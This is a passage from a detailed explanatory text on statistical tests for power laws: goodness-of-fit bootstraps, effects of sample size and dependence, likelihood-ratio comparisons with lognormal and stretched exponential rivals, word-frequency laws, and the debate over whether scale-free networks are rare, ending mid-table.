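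Goldstein and colleagues measured the difference by simulation. At each of 14 sample sizes, they generated 10,000 whole-number datasets from power laws with random exponents between 1.5 and 4, fitted a power law to each dataset, and recorded the distance between the data and the fit. With 1,000 values, 10% of the datasets had a distance above 0.0186. The standard table puts this cutoff at about 0.039, roughly twice as high. This is partly because the table is for continuous data, and whole-number data have fewer points where a gap can appear.

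They then applied the corrected table to the number of papers per author in a collection of 900 papers on complex networks. The fit for the 1,354 authors had an exponent of 2.544 and a distance of 0.0117, well below the table's limit, so the test did not rule out a power law.

The corrected table still assumes that x_min is known. Choosing the x_min that gives the smallest distance reduces the distance further, so even the corrected limits are then too high. The bootstrap avoids this because it repeats the search on every artificial dataset. It also uses the fitted exponent, whereas the table averages over a range of exponents.

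### How many values the test needs

A high p-value from a small sample is weak evidence for a power law. Clauset and colleagues repeated their experiment on power-law, lognormal and exponential data at different sample sizes. In samples of up to about 100 values, the average p-value stayed above 0.1 for all three distributions. In larger samples it fell towards zero for the lognormal and exponential data but stayed high for the power-law data.

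Larger samples make it easier to rule out a power law because chance gaps shrink as 1/√n, while the difference between the true distribution and the closest power law does not shrink. With x_min fixed at 15, the best-fitting power law differs from the exponential by at most about 0.07 and from the lognormal by at most about 0.04. One in ten samples of 100 values from a true power law has a gap above 0.10, which is larger than either difference. At 1,000 values that threshold falls to 0.03, and both differences exceed it. The threshold falls below the difference at roughly 200 values for the exponential and 600 for the lognormal.

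Only values above x_min count towards these numbers. About 11% of the values from that lognormal exceed 15, so getting 600 of them takes more than 5,000 values in total. The required total grows as x_min rises. A reader who sees only "p = 0.4, n = 5,000" can't tell whether the test used 4,000 values or 80, so n_tail should accompany every p-value.

### Very large samples

The same arithmetic causes the opposite problem in large datasets. With a million values above a fixed cutoff, a gap of 0.001 is enough to reject the power law. Natural processes are unlikely to follow a two-parameter formula that closely, and Altmann observes that large databases invariably make deviations from statistical laws significant. A rejection then shows that the formula is not exact, which few people would have expected it to be.

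The search for x_min sometimes hides a departure from a power law. For example, a density proportional to (x + k)^(−α), with k a positive constant, approaches a power law at large x but does not follow one exactly above any cutoff. As the sample grows, a bend becomes visible above cutoffs that used to pass, and the KS rule tends to select a higher x_min. The data above x_min may keep passing the test, but they make up a shrinking share of the whole. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the estimated exponent still approached the true one in such cases.

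For large samples, the size of the deviation is more informative than the p-value. The simplest measure of it is D. If D = 0.002, the fitted share of tail values above any level is within 0.2 percentage points of the observed share. A fit this close may be good enough for most purposes, whatever the p-value.

D reveals little about the largest values, however. If one value in 10,000 exceeds some high level and the fitted curve predicts two, the prediction is wrong by a factor of two, but the gap there is only 0.0001. Anyone who cares about the extremes should also report the ratio of observed to predicted counts at a few high levels, such as those that 1% and 0.1% of tail values would exceed under the fitted curve. The size at which random subsamples begin to fail the test is also useful, because a power law that passes with up to 100,000 values is a much better approximation than one that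 fails at 500.

### Why one simulation rejected 40% of true power laws

A goodness-of-fit test with a 5% threshold should reject no more than 5% of samples drawn from true power laws. Jerez-Lillo, Rodrigues and Ramos (2023), in *Scale-free networks*, checked this for whole-number data by drawing 1,000 samples from true power laws at each of five sample sizes from 100 to 500. The KS test rejected around 40% of them.

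Three other tests stayed close to 5%. They convert each value into its cumulative probability under the fitted model. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér-von Mises statistic adds up the squared departures from even spacing, whereas the KS distance uses only the largest. The Anderson-Darling statistic gives extra weight to departures at the two ends, and the Watson statistic is unaffected by a shift of all the probabilities in the same direction.

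The KS distance itself is probably not the cause of the 40%. Another simulation in the same paper used data from power laws whose exponent changes at one or two points, and it ran the KS test in the software package that the other three tests had used from the start. At the 5% threshold, the KS test then rejected only 1% to 2% of true models, when it should have rejected about 5%.

For the KS test with the 40% result, Jerez-Lillo and colleagues instead used Clauset and colleagues' published code, changed slightly so they could supply the exponent. They don't explain the false rejections, but two translations of the original code, one into R by Dubroca (2012) and one into Python by Clauset and Ornstein (2011), suggest a possible cause. In both, the user supplies x_min, and the program computes D for the real data at that cutoff alone. But for each artificial dataset, it tries every cutoff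 and keeps the smallest D.

Searching for x_min in every artificial dataset is correct if the user found x_min by the same search on the real data. But in a simulation the true x_min is known, and it is natural to supply it. The test then fits the original dataset at one fixed cutoff, but chooses the best-fitting of many cutoffs for each artificial dataset. This makes the artificial distances too small, which makes the p-value too small.

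That explanation is an inference from the code, but the paper's results on real networks fit it. Jerez-Lillo and colleagues tested 3,669 lists of node degrees, this time searching for x_min. Of the 1,953 lists from technological networks, 76% passed the KS test at the 10% threshold. A test that rejected 40% of true power laws would have passed only about 60% of these lists, even if every one followed a power law.

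The function in poweRlaw avoids this error by estimating x_min on the real data before it starts the bootstrap, so it searches for x_min in both the real and artificial datasets. Clauset and Ornstein include an option that holds x_min fixed in the artificial datasets, which is the right choice when the cutoff is known in advance. For whole numbers, both translations consider only exponents from 1.5 to 3.5 by default, so steeper power laws need a wider range.

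The choice of statistic still makes some difference. Of all 3,669 lists, 2,045 (56%) passed the KS test and 2,359 (64%) passed the Watson test. The two tests gave different results for 494 lists, 404 of which passed only the Watson test.

Jerez-Lillo and colleagues recommend the Watson test because it had a correct rejection rate and good power. In one comparison, they generated data whose exponent changed twice and fitted a model that allowed only one change. With 100 values, the Watson test detected the error in 26% to 32% of samples, while the other three tests detected it in 2% or fewer. With 500 values, all four detected it in at least 87%.

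### A test built for whole-number power laws

*A goodness-of-fit test for the Zeta distribution with unknown parameter* (Ebner and Hlubinka, 2026) presents a different test, for the zeta distribution. This is the power law on whole numbers starting at 1, where the probability of k is proportional to k^(−α).

The test starts from an imaginary counter that moves at random, from k to k + 1 at rate 1 and from k to k − 1 at rate (k/(k − 1))^α. Steps from k to k + 1 balance steps from k + 1 to k for every k if and only if the share of time the counter spends at each k is proportional to k^(−α).

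The expected rate of change of any bounded function of the counter is therefore zero in a zeta distribution. The test computes this rate from the data for the functions t^k, with t from 0 to 1, and adds up the squares. A large total is evidence against the power law. The critical value again comes from a bootstrap that refits the power law to each artificial sample.

Ebner and Hlubinka compared their test with four other kinds, using samples of 100 values and 10,000 repetitions per case. When the samples came from a power law, all the tests rejected 3% to 5% of them at the 5% threshold. The table gives some of the rejection rates for samples from other distributions. The geometric distribution is the whole-number version of the exponential, and its mean here matches that of the power law with the stated exponent.

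| True distribution | New test | Cramér-von Mises |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, matched to α = 2.5 | 90–93% | 100% |
| Geometric, matched to α = 3.5 | 48% | 45% |
| Power law with α = 2, cut off above 10 | 13% | 28% |
| Power law with α = 2, even numbers raised by 50% and odd numbers lowered by 50% | 96–97% | 93% |
| Power law with α = 3 up to 10, geometric tail above | 4–5% | 4% |

No test was best for every distribution. The new test is most sensitive to errors among the smallest counts, so it suits the distribution with alternating probabilities but not the one that stops at 10.

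The last row matters most for claims about tails. No test in the comparison rejected more than 8% of these samples, hardly more than it would reject by chance. A power law with α = 3 has only about 0.4% of its values above 10, so about two-thirds of samples of 100 contain no value that large, and no statistic can detect a wrong tail in data that don't include it.

### Data that depend on each other

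All these tests assume that the values are independent draws. To show what can happen when they are not, Gerlach and Altmann (2019, *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*) built a sequence that follows a power law exactly in the long run but in which each value depends on the one before.

The target is a power law with α = 1.5 on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. At each step, the program proposes a new value. With probability 0.01 it draws the proposal from the power law, and otherwise it picks one of the numbers within 5 of the current value. It then accepts or refuses the proposal by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard way of making a random sequence settle into a chosen distribution. The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

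A = g(x′ → x)·p(x′) / (g(x → x′)·p(x)),

where p is the power law and g(x → x′) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. If the program refuses, it repeats the current value. From 10, for example, it accepts a proposed step to 12 about 76% of the time, because 12 is that much less probable than 10.

As the sequence grows, the share of each number approaches the power law. But the sequence stays in one region for many steps until a fresh draw moves it, so a finite stretch over-represents some regions and misses others. The standard test rejected the power law far more often than the nominal 5% of the time, even in short sequences, and almost always in long ones. More data do not help, because the distance between the data and the fitted curve shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the length of the sequence, while the distance above which the test rejects, calculated for independent data, shrinks at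 the same rate and stays smaller.

Gerlach and Altmann estimate how much independent information such a sequence contains. They compute the autocorrelation, the correlation between values a given number of steps apart, and compare it with the autocorrelation of shuffled copies. The correlation time τ* is the shortest separation at which they can no longer tell the two apart. The effective sample size N* is the number of points N divided by τ*. For 100,000 points, τ* was 407, so N* was 245. The usual formula would understate the standard error of α̂ by a factor of about 20, the square root of 407.

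Their remedy has three steps:

1. Shuffle the data and pick n values at random.
2. Run the usual fit and test on those n values. Repeat this many times and for many values of n.
3. Read off the result at n = N*.

In the constructed example, the rejection rate was then 5% for every n below N*, as it should be. If τ* is uncertain, the analyst can work backwards from the n at which rejections become common. If that n is 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000, the data rule out the law only if values 100 steps apart are already independent.

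The standard test rejected the law proposed for each of the four real datasets tested. Only two of those laws are power laws in the recorded variable.

- **Earthquakes.** The Gutenberg-Richter law states that earthquake magnitudes follow an exponential distribution, which is equivalent to a power law for the energy released. The data were 59,555 earthquakes in Southern California from 1981 to 2010. The law would fail only if earthquakes about 100 events apart, or some 20 days, were independent. The estimated τ* was 791 events, so the rejection disappeared.
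- **Gaps between words.** The proposed law was a stretched exponential for the number of words between one "the" and the next in *Moby Dick*, with 14,042 gaps. This rejection disappeared too.
- **Word frequencies.** For a power law in the ranks of the 264,971 words of *Ulysses*, Gerlach and Altmann call the outcome uncertain.
- **The Internet.** The data were 107,720 links among 34,761 networks that make up the Internet, with the networks ranked by number of links. The power law failed even after the correction.

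The two reversals support the laws less than they may seem to. The correction removes the false rejections by discarding nearly all the data, so the test could easily miss a real deviation. For the earthquakes, N* is only about 75, which gives the test little power. Gerlach and Altmann stress that failing to reject a law never confirms it.

The Internet result has its own problems. A network has no natural time order, so they had to create one by walking from link to link, with random jumps about half the time. A different walk would give a different τ*. They also fitted the power law to all observed ranks, with no lower cutoff. The simulation by Corral and colleagues showed that a test on observed ranks can reject even an exact power law. The result therefore counts against a single power law for all ranks, but it is much weaker evidence about the tail of the degree distribution.

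### What a rejection means

The p-value tests three assumptions together: the values above x_min follow an exact power law, they have no upper limit, and they are independent. If the analyst treated the real and artificial data alike, a low p-value shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

For dependent data, the analyst can follow Gerlach and Altmann and find the longest correlation time at which the test still rejects the power law. If that time is longer than any plausible correlation in the data, dependence does not explain the rejection. If the values have an upper limit, the fitted curve and the artificial data need the same limit. Setting x_min too low can also cause a rejection, so it is worth checking whether the power law passes at a somewhat higher cutoff that still leaves plenty of data.

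If the rejection holds after these checks, the exact power law is wrong over the tested range. The distribution may still be heavy-tailed and satisfy regular variation, which allows deviations from a power law at any finite size. Other familiar distributions, such as the lognormal, may fit the same values even worse, and only a direct comparison with the power law can show whether they do.

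## Can a power law be told apart from a lognormal or a stretched exponential?

A direct comparison of two fitted curves works only if they differ by more than the scatter in the data. Over a limited range, the power law, lognormal and stretched exponential are very close, as their slopes on log-log axes show.

### How closely the rivals follow a power law

The local exponent of a density is its downward slope at a given x on log-log axes. For a power law it is α everywhere. For a lognormal, as noted earlier, it is 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ², which rises by 2.303/σ² for every tenfold increase in x, or by 0.58 if σ = 2. For a stretched exponential, differentiating the logarithm of the density with respect to ln x gives

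local exponent = 1 − β + βλx^β.

Here the last term grows by a factor of 10^β per tenfold increase. The factor is 3.2 for β = 0.5, which bends the curve sharply, but only 1.26 for β = 0.1. The table shows several curves that all start with a local exponent of 2.5 at the lower cutoff.

| Curve | At x_min | At 10·x_min | At 100·x_min | At 1,000·x_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
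| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 2.50 | 2.76 | 3.01 | 3.27 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 3.65 | 4.23 |
| Stretched exponential, β = 0.05 | 2.50 | 2.69 | 2.90 | 3.14 |
| Stretched exponential, β = 0.1 | 2.50 | 2.91 | 3.44 | 4.09 |

The differences are large on the right of the table, where there are hardly any data. In a power law with α = 2.5, only about 32 of every 1,000 tail values exceed 10·x_min, and about one exceeds 100·x_min. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the range where the exponents differ little.

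Published figures for this drift can differ by a factor of two, depending on how the exponent is defined. In *Gibrat's law for cities*, Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009) calculate that the apparent exponent of a lognormal with σ = 3.4 changes by no more than 0.3 over a thousandfold range. They define the exponent as the average slope between 1 and x, which changes half as fast as the slope at x. The slope at x changes by 0.6 over the same range.

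### The likelihood-ratio test

Clauset and colleagues compare models with a test that Vuong published in 1989. It measures how much more probable the data are under one fitted model than under the other, and checks whether chance could explain the difference.

1. Fit both models by maximum likelihood to the same n values above the same x_min.
2. For each value, compute d_i = ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i), where p₁ is the fitted power law and p₂ the fitted rival.
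3. Add these up to get the log-likelihood ratio R = Σ d_i. A positive R favours the power law.
4. Compute s, the standard deviation of the d_i, and the normalized ratio R/(s√n).
5. Compute p = erfc(|R|/(s√(2n))).

If the models are equally good on average, the normalized ratio follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, and p is the chance of a ratio at least as far from zero as the observed one. Clauset and colleagues trust the sign of R if p is below 0.1 and otherwise treat the result as "undecided". In the goodness-of-fit test, by contrast, a small p-value counts against the power law.

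For the seven values from the earlier example, the power law has a log-likelihood of −12.13 and the exponential −12.19, so R = 0.06. The individual d_i range from −0.67 to 0.72, with s = 0.45. The normalized ratio is 0.05 and p is 0.96, so these data give no reason to prefer either model.

Both models need the same x_min because every value adds a term to the log-likelihood, so a total over 500 values can't be compared with one over 5,000. But the shared x_min usually comes from the KS rule, which picks the range where the power law fits best, and this gives the power law an advantage. The choice of x_min can also change many of the results. In *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, Ferres and Gonçalves (2026) used the test to compare a power law with a cutoff to a lognormal, for the distances travelled by individual mobile-phone users in Chile. They classified each user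 as lognormal, power law or undecided, and about a third were undecided before the country's Covid lockdown. When they replaced a fixed x_min of 0.5 km with one fitted to each user, only 43.6% of the classifications stayed the same.

The formula for p also assumes that neither family of models contains the other. A power law with an exponential cutoff breaks this assumption, because it becomes a pure power law when λ = 0. The larger family always fits at least as well, so R is zero or negative, and the test is whether R is more negative than chance would make it. If the pure power law is true, 2|R| approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives p = erfc(√|R|). A small p rules out the pure power law, while a large p shows only that the data do not require the cutoff. Borderline values call for caution, because the standard theory assumes that λ can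 fall on either side of zero, but here it cannot be negative.

Clauset and colleagues measured error rates on artificial data drawn from a power law with α = 2.5 and a lognormal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size. When they chose a model by the sign of R alone, they often chose the wrong one in samples of moderate size. Counting only results with p below 0.05 reduced the error rate to a few per thousand, even in fairly small samples, but left many samples undecided.

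Those samples contained every value in full, but real counts are often incomplete. A forest survey, for example, may record only a tenth of the trees of each species. Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki (2024), in *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions*, simulated this by keeping each individual with a fixed probability. They could still estimate the exponent fairly well, because subsampling mostly distorts the small counts and leaves the far tail close to the original power law. But the procedure of Clauset and colleagues, which uses a goodness-of-fit test and likelihood ratios, wrongly rejected the power law in a large share of the subsamples. Subsampling also made lognormals look straighter on log-log axes.

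### The power law as a limiting case

The lognormal and the stretched exponential also contain the power law, but only as a limit. If μ = ln x_min − (α − 1)σ² and σ grows, the lognormal's local exponent at x_min stays at α while its drift per decade of x, 2.303/σ², shrinks towards zero, so the curve above x_min approaches a power law. The stretched exponential approaches the same power law if β shrinks to zero while βλ·x_min^β stays at α − 1.

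For continuous data, the best lognormal or stretched exponential can therefore match the best power law arbitrarily closely. If the fit allows all parameter values, R cannot be meaningfully positive. Yet Clauset and colleagues report that R becomes increasingly positive as samples from a true power law grow, and they find positive values for several real datasets. Their parameter search must have excluded or stopped short of the values at which the lognormal approaches a power law, so their error rates apply to a restricted set of lognormals. Without such a restriction, the test can favour the lognormal or indicate that it is unnecessary, but it can never favour the power law.

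Restricting the lognormal's parameters can be reasonable. A lognormal with σ = 10 closely approximates a power law with α = 2.5 above x_min, but its μ must be 150 below ln x_min, and fewer than one in 10^50 of its values would then exceed x_min. Such a lognormal can describe the tail alone, but not a whole dataset in which 1% of the values are in the tail.

If a single lognormal must describe the whole dataset, the share of values above x_min largely determines the bend. Suppose 1% of the values exceed x_min, so that ln x_min is 2.33 standard deviations above μ. The local exponent there is 1 + 2.33/σ, so an exponent of 2.5 requires σ ≈ 1.55. The exponent then rises by almost 1 over the next tenfold range, which is far easier to detect than the drifts in the table.

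This argument fails if the data mix several lognormals. Ferres and Gonçalves argue that human travel is such a mixture, with separate lognormals for trips within neighbourhoods, cities and regions. For 1,537 users with at least 300 trips each, they tested the longest fifth of each person's trips and samples of the same size from the pooled trips of the whole population. They rejected a power law for 52.9% of the individual users but only 16.7% of the pooled samples. Pooling can thus produce a tail that looks more like a power law than the individual users' tails do.

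### Information criteria

Many analysts rank models by an information criterion instead. The Akaike criterion is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood. The Bayesian criterion is k·ln n − 2 ln L, where n is the number of data points. Lower values are better for both. A lognormal has one more parameter than a power law, so its Akaike value is lower only if its log-likelihood is higher by more than 1. Under the Bayesian criterion the required margin is ½ ln n, or about 3.5 for 1,000 data points. The chi-squared test for nested models, with a threshold of p = 0.1, requires a margin of 1.35.

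These margins can lead to different choices. For sightings of North American birds, Clauset and colleagues found that adding an exponential cutoff raised the log-likelihood by 1.24 for the 66 species in the tail. That gain is large enough for the Akaike criterion to select the cutoff, but it is below the Bayesian criterion's margin of 2.1, so the Bayesian criterion selects the pure power law. The nested test gives p = 0.12, so the data do not rule out the pure power law.

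An information criterion also selects one model when the top candidates are almost tied, unless the analyst requires a minimum lead. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses one to compare five curves for how the benefit of correctly ordered context declines with distance in a text. A power law fit best in eight of ten collections of texts, a lognormal curve in Japanese literary prose, and a stretched exponential in spontaneous English speech, with the power law a close second in the last two. Vuong's test on independent draws would not apply here because the curves describe a measured effect rather than a distribution of values. An information criterion can be used if the model includes the scatter around the curve.

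### The most powerful test against the lognormal

A general goodness-of-fit test has to detect every kind of departure from a power law, so it is weak at detecting any particular one. Malevergne and colleagues instead test only for the lognormal, using the logarithms y_i = ln(x_i/u), where u is the lower cutoff. If the x_i follow a power law above u, the y_i follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, whereas if the x_i are lognormal above u, the y_i follow a normal distribution cut off below zero, and their standard deviation is smaller than their mean.

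The test statistic c is the coefficient of variation of the y_i (their standard deviation divided by their mean), capped at 1. The test rejects the power law in favour of the lognormal when c is far enough below 1. Del Castillo and Puig proved in 1999 that this is the uniformly most powerful unbiased test. "Unbiased" means that it rejects a false power law at least as often as a true one. "Uniformly most powerful" means that, among unbiased tests with the same rate of false rejections, it has the best chance of detecting a lognormal, whatever the lognormal's parameters.

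In large samples from a true power law, c has a standard error of about 1/√n, so a test at the 5% level rejects the power law if c is below roughly 1 − 1.645/√n. A lognormal with σ = 2 and a local exponent of 2.5 at the cutoff has c ≈ 0.94. The threshold reaches that level at about 700 values, where the test detects the lognormal about half the time. With σ = 3, c is about 0.96, and the same detection rate requires about 2,100 values.

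A test based on c can need far fewer values than the KS test. For the lognormal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2 above a cutoff of 15, the rough calculation in the previous section gave 600 values for the KS test at the 10% level. The same kind of calculation gives about 90 for c.

Malevergne and colleagues used the test to settle a dispute about American cities. Eeckhout had argued in 2004 that the sizes of all cities and towns follow a lognormal with σ = 1.25. Levy replied that a power law fit the largest 0.6% much better. Both had used general tests with little power to separate the two distributions. The targeted test did not reject a power law for roughly the 1,000 largest cities, which hold more than half the population, but clearly rejected it once smaller cities were included. The density exponent in the tail was about 2.4 ± 0.1, which excludes the value of 2 implied by Auerbach's rule.

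The test's failure to reject the power law is evidence against a lognormal with σ = 1.25. Under that lognormal, the largest 1,000 cities would have c ≈ 0.89, well below the rejection threshold of about 0.95, so the test would very probably have rejected the power law. It could still have missed a lognormal with a much larger σ that applies only to the tail.

Ferres and Gonçalves calculated the same ratio for samples of two million trips, at every possible cutoff. It was above 1 for cutoffs between about 10 and 30 km and below 1 between 50 and 800 km, and their two-sided test rejected a power law at 97% to 98% of the cutoffs. A one-sided test would have ignored the values above 1, which a mixture of short-range and long-range trips can produce. With 1,000 to 100,000 trips, the usual size of earlier studies, the tail still passed as a power law.

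### What 24 datasets showed

Clauset and colleagues applied their whole procedure to 24 datasets that other researchers had linked to power laws. The goodness-of-fit test did not reject a power law in 17 of them, but rejected it in the other seven: earthquakes, forest fires, personal wealth, the sizes of web downloads, visits to websites, links to websites and the metabolic network of a bacterium. Since Corral and Deluca found that the procedure sometimes rejects true power-law tails, a few of these rejections could be wrong.

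The likelihood ratios weakened the case for a power law in most of the 17 datasets. The table shows four of the datasets. It gives the normalized ratio for the first three rival distributions and R itself for the power law with a cutoff, with p-values in parentheses.

| Result | Words in *Moby Dick* | Populations of US cities | Telephone calls received | Sizes of web downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
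| Values in tail | 2,958 | 580 | 102,592 | 6,794 |
| Goodness-of-fit p | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Against lognormal | 0.395 (0.69) | −0.090 (0.93) | −2.03 (0.04) | 1.77 (0.08) |
| Against exponential | 9.09 (0.00) | 3.65 (0.00) | 35.0 (0.00) | 11.8 (0.00) |
| Against stretched exponential | 4.13 (0.00) | 0.204 (0.84) | 14.3 (0.00) | 2.65 (0.01) |
| Against power law with cutoff | −0.899 (0.18) | −0.123 (0.62) | −30.2 (0.00) | 0.000 (1.00) |

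The city data rule out an exponential but cannot distinguish a power law from a lognormal or a stretched exponential. Clauset and colleagues call the support for a power law "moderate", a rating they give to ten datasets. Eight of the ten have fewer than 600 values in the tail, so it is not surprising that no distribution clearly fits best.

The power law comfortably passes the goodness-of-fit test on the telephone call data, with more than 100,000 values. But the lognormal fits better, and adding a cutoff to the power law raises the log-likelihood by 30, far more than would be expected by chance. The KS distance is insensitive to the far end of the tail, where a cutoff has most of its effect, so even in a large sample, a power law with a high p-value still needs to be compared with the alternatives.

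Clauset and colleagues exclude the lognormal for only one dataset, the web downloads. This doesn't support the power law, because it fails its own goodness-of-fit test on the same data. The exclusion is also doubtful. The data are continuous, so an unrestricted lognormal should have fit at least as well as the power law, which rules out a positive ratio like the 1.77 they report. The same objection applies to the positive ratios for the stretched exponential in the other continuous datasets, such as book sales, where Clauset and colleagues treat it as ruled out.

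They rate the support for a power law as "good" in one dataset, "moderate" in ten and absent in three. In the other ten they favour a power law with a cutoff, though only weakly for surnames. In many of those ten, a lognormal or a stretched exponential may also fit well.

### How strong is the case for words?

Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* received the top rating, "good". The fit covers the 2,958 words that occur at least seven times, out of 18,855, and gives α = 1.95 ± 0.02. Clauset and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives is plausible. Their table supports this for the exponential and the stretched exponential, but the comparison with the lognormal has a p-value of 0.69, which by their rule favors neither distribution.

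Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues studied many more texts, 31,075 in English, but they compared versions of Zipf's law with each other and included no lognormal. As described earlier, a power law in the exceedance probability fitted better than one in the share of words with each count, but this advantage depends on the length of the text. The share-of-words version did slightly better in texts of up to about 13,000 words, but it fitted almost none of those above 100,000, while the exceedance version still fitted many texts of more than 200,000 words. A third version, which Mandelbrot derived by assuming a power law in the true underlying ranks, fitted hardly any texts.

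These tests are demanding because a single adjustable exponent has to fit every word, including those that occur only once. The fitted density exponents cluster around 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and fall somewhat as texts get longer.

The same study shows that a likelihood ratio test can significantly favour one model even when neither fits the data. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues also ran Vuong's test between the first two versions. Where only one version had passed the goodness-of-fit test, Vuong's test either favoured that version or was inconclusive. But about 15,000 texts fitted neither version, and the test still significantly favoured one over the other in 11,941 of them.

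Word frequencies in very large collections of text are also hard to fit with a single power law. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, summarizes earlier measurements in which the density exponent is about 1.7 for rare words and about 2 for common ones, with the change at a frequency of roughly one in 10,000 words. A pure power law cannot have two exponents, and a lognormal cannot easily produce a bend in one place.

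De Giuli's own contribution is a model in which a lognormal looks like Zipf's law. It generates sentences from random grammars. Each grammar has rules that split one hidden symbol into two, and further rules that turn a hidden symbol into a word. The logarithm of each rule's weight is a random draw from a normal distribution. De Giuli derives that the frequencies with which the word rules occur then follow

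P(f) ∝ f^(−b)·exp(−ε·(ln f)²)

over a wide range, where b and ε depend on the grammar and the size of the vocabulary. This is a lognormal with σ² = 1/(2ε). For real languages De Giuli estimates ε at about 0.01, which makes σ about 7. The local exponent then changes by less than 0.05 per tenfold increase in frequency, or about 0.1 over several such steps.

For rare English words, the model predicts a density exponent of 1.63, compared with a measured 1.68 ± 0.10. Its predictions are within measurement error for six of the seven languages compared. But some of its parameters come from how fast vocabulary grows in the same languages. The derivation is also for rules rather than words, and several rules can produce the same word. De Giuli found a similar range of near-power-law behaviour for words in simulations.

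The lognormal result also follows partly from the model's assumption of lognormal rule weights. It shows that a lognormal process could produce the observed exponents, but not that language works this way. The drift is small but should be measurable. With a local exponent of 1.63 at the cutoff and σ = 7, the coefficient of variation would be about 0.96, and the targeted test would need roughly 2,000 distinct words. Large collections contain far more, but the test would have to use only words rarer than one in 10,000 and set an upper limit at that frequency, so that the bend there did not itself cause the rejection.

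## Are scale-free networks rare?

Network scientists have argued for more than two decades about whether the degrees of real networks, the number of connections each node has, follow a power law. They call a network scale-free if its degrees do, so that most nodes have few connections and a few hubs have very many. Tests on large collections of real networks have classified anywhere from 4% to about half of them as scale-free.

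### How the claim spread

The first known example of a scale-free network dates from 1965, when Derek de Solla Price counted citations between scientific papers. As *Cooperative behaviour in complex systems* (2009) recounts, he found power laws in both the number of citations that papers receive and the number they give. He explained the pattern by "cumulative advantage", meaning that a popular paper is more likely to attract new citations.

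The idea became famous in 1999, when Barabási and Albert reported the same pattern in very different systems in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. The density exponent α was 2.3 for 212,250 film actors (linked if they had appeared in the same film), 2.1 for links to 325,729 web pages, about 4 for the 4,941 nodes of the western United States power grid, and 3 for citations. Barabási and Albert expected the pattern to be "a generic property of many complex networks".

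They also proposed a mechanism. The network grows by one node per step, and each new node attaches m links to existing nodes, choosing them with probability proportional to their degree (preferential attachment). After t steps there are about mt links, each with two ends, so the degrees add up to about 2mt. A node with degree k therefore gains links at a rate of m·k/(2mt) = k/(2t) per step, and a node that joined at step s has a degree of about m·√(t/s). The nodes with a degree above k are those that joined before step m²t/k², which is a share m²/k² of the total. The exceedance probability therefore falls as k⁻², which gives α = 3. In simulations without preferential attachment, the degree distribution fell off exponentially.

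Similar findings followed in other fields. The brothers Michalis, Petros and Christos Faloutsos reported a power law with α ≈ 2.4 for the networks that make up the Internet, according to *Mathematical and Algorithmic Analysis of Network and Biological Data* (2014), and biologists reported power laws for interactions between proteins. The standard of evidence was low. The network scientist Petter Holme, who entered the field in those years, recalls in a blog post that he judged log-log plots by eye, sometimes squinting at the screen from an angle. Any curve with a straight stretch in the middle could pass, because he and his colleagues excused a bend at low degrees on the grounds that a power law concerns the tail, and a bend at high degrees on the grounds that the network was finite.

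### Early objections

According to Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, Jones and Handcock probably published the first paper to use statistical tests against claims that networks are scale-free, in 2003. Two years later Li, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, objected that the field had no consistent definition of a scale-free graph, and called its most celebrated claims about the Internet and biology "verifiably false". Tanaka, Yi and Doyle (2005), in *Some protein interaction data do not exhibit power law statistics*, disputed the claim for protein interactions, and in 2006 Khanin and Wit found little support for it in a small collection of biological networks.

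Incomplete data raised a separate problem. Stumpf, Wiuf and May (2005), in *Subnets of scale-free networks are not scale-free*, considered a survey that picks each node with probability p and records only the links among the picked nodes. A picked node therefore keeps each of its links with probability p. This sampling preserves the form of the degree distribution in classical random graphs, where every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, but it does not preserve a power law.

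The distortion is mostly at the low end, as with the subsampled counts that Sormunen and colleagues studied. In an exact power law with α = 2.5, nodes with one link are 5.7 times as common as nodes with two. If a random half of the nodes disappears, the ratio rises to 6.9 among the remaining nodes that still have links.

*Topological and statistical analyses of gene regulatory networks reveal unifying yet quantitatively different properties* (2018) describes gene networks that stay scale-free when a survey samples links instead of nodes, which is closer to how biologists map them. Sampling can also create a false power law. Maps of the Internet that trace the routes of data packets may show one even if every node really has the same degree. Han and colleagues showed that a sparse sample of an ordinary random network can look scale-free. But *Deducing topology of protein-protein interaction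 networks from experimentally measured sub-networks* points out that this happens only when the sample's average degree is below 2, and most measured protein networks have a higher one.

### A test on 928 data sets

Broido and Clauset (2019) ran the largest test in *Scale-free networks are rare*, using 928 data sets from the Index of Complex Networks, an online catalogue of research data. About half the data sets were biological, a third were social or technological, and a sixth concerned information or transport. The networks ranged from hundreds to millions of nodes.

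Many of these networks have more than one list of degrees. A web page has both incoming and outgoing links, and a network that changes over time has different degrees at each date. Broido and Clauset therefore broke each data set down into simple graphs, which have undirected, unweighted links and so one degree per node. In a preprint with the same title, Broido and Clauset (2018) explain that a directed network yields three lists, for incoming, outgoing and total degrees. A directed network with T snapshots in time yields 3(T + 1) lists, because they also combine all the snapshots into one network.

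The published version began with 18,448 graphs. It kept only those whose average degree was above 2 and below the square root of the number of nodes, on the grounds that the others were too sparse or too dense to be scale-free. This left 3,662 graphs. Most of the discarded graphs came from a few data sets. The results count data sets rather than individual graphs, so a network with many snapshots does not dominate the results.

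Broido and Clauset ran the full procedure of Clauset and colleagues on each list of degrees, including likelihood-ratio comparisons between the power law and four alternative distributions. For each comparison, the table gives the share of data sets that favoured the power law and the share that favoured the alternative.

| Rival | Power law better | Undecided | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
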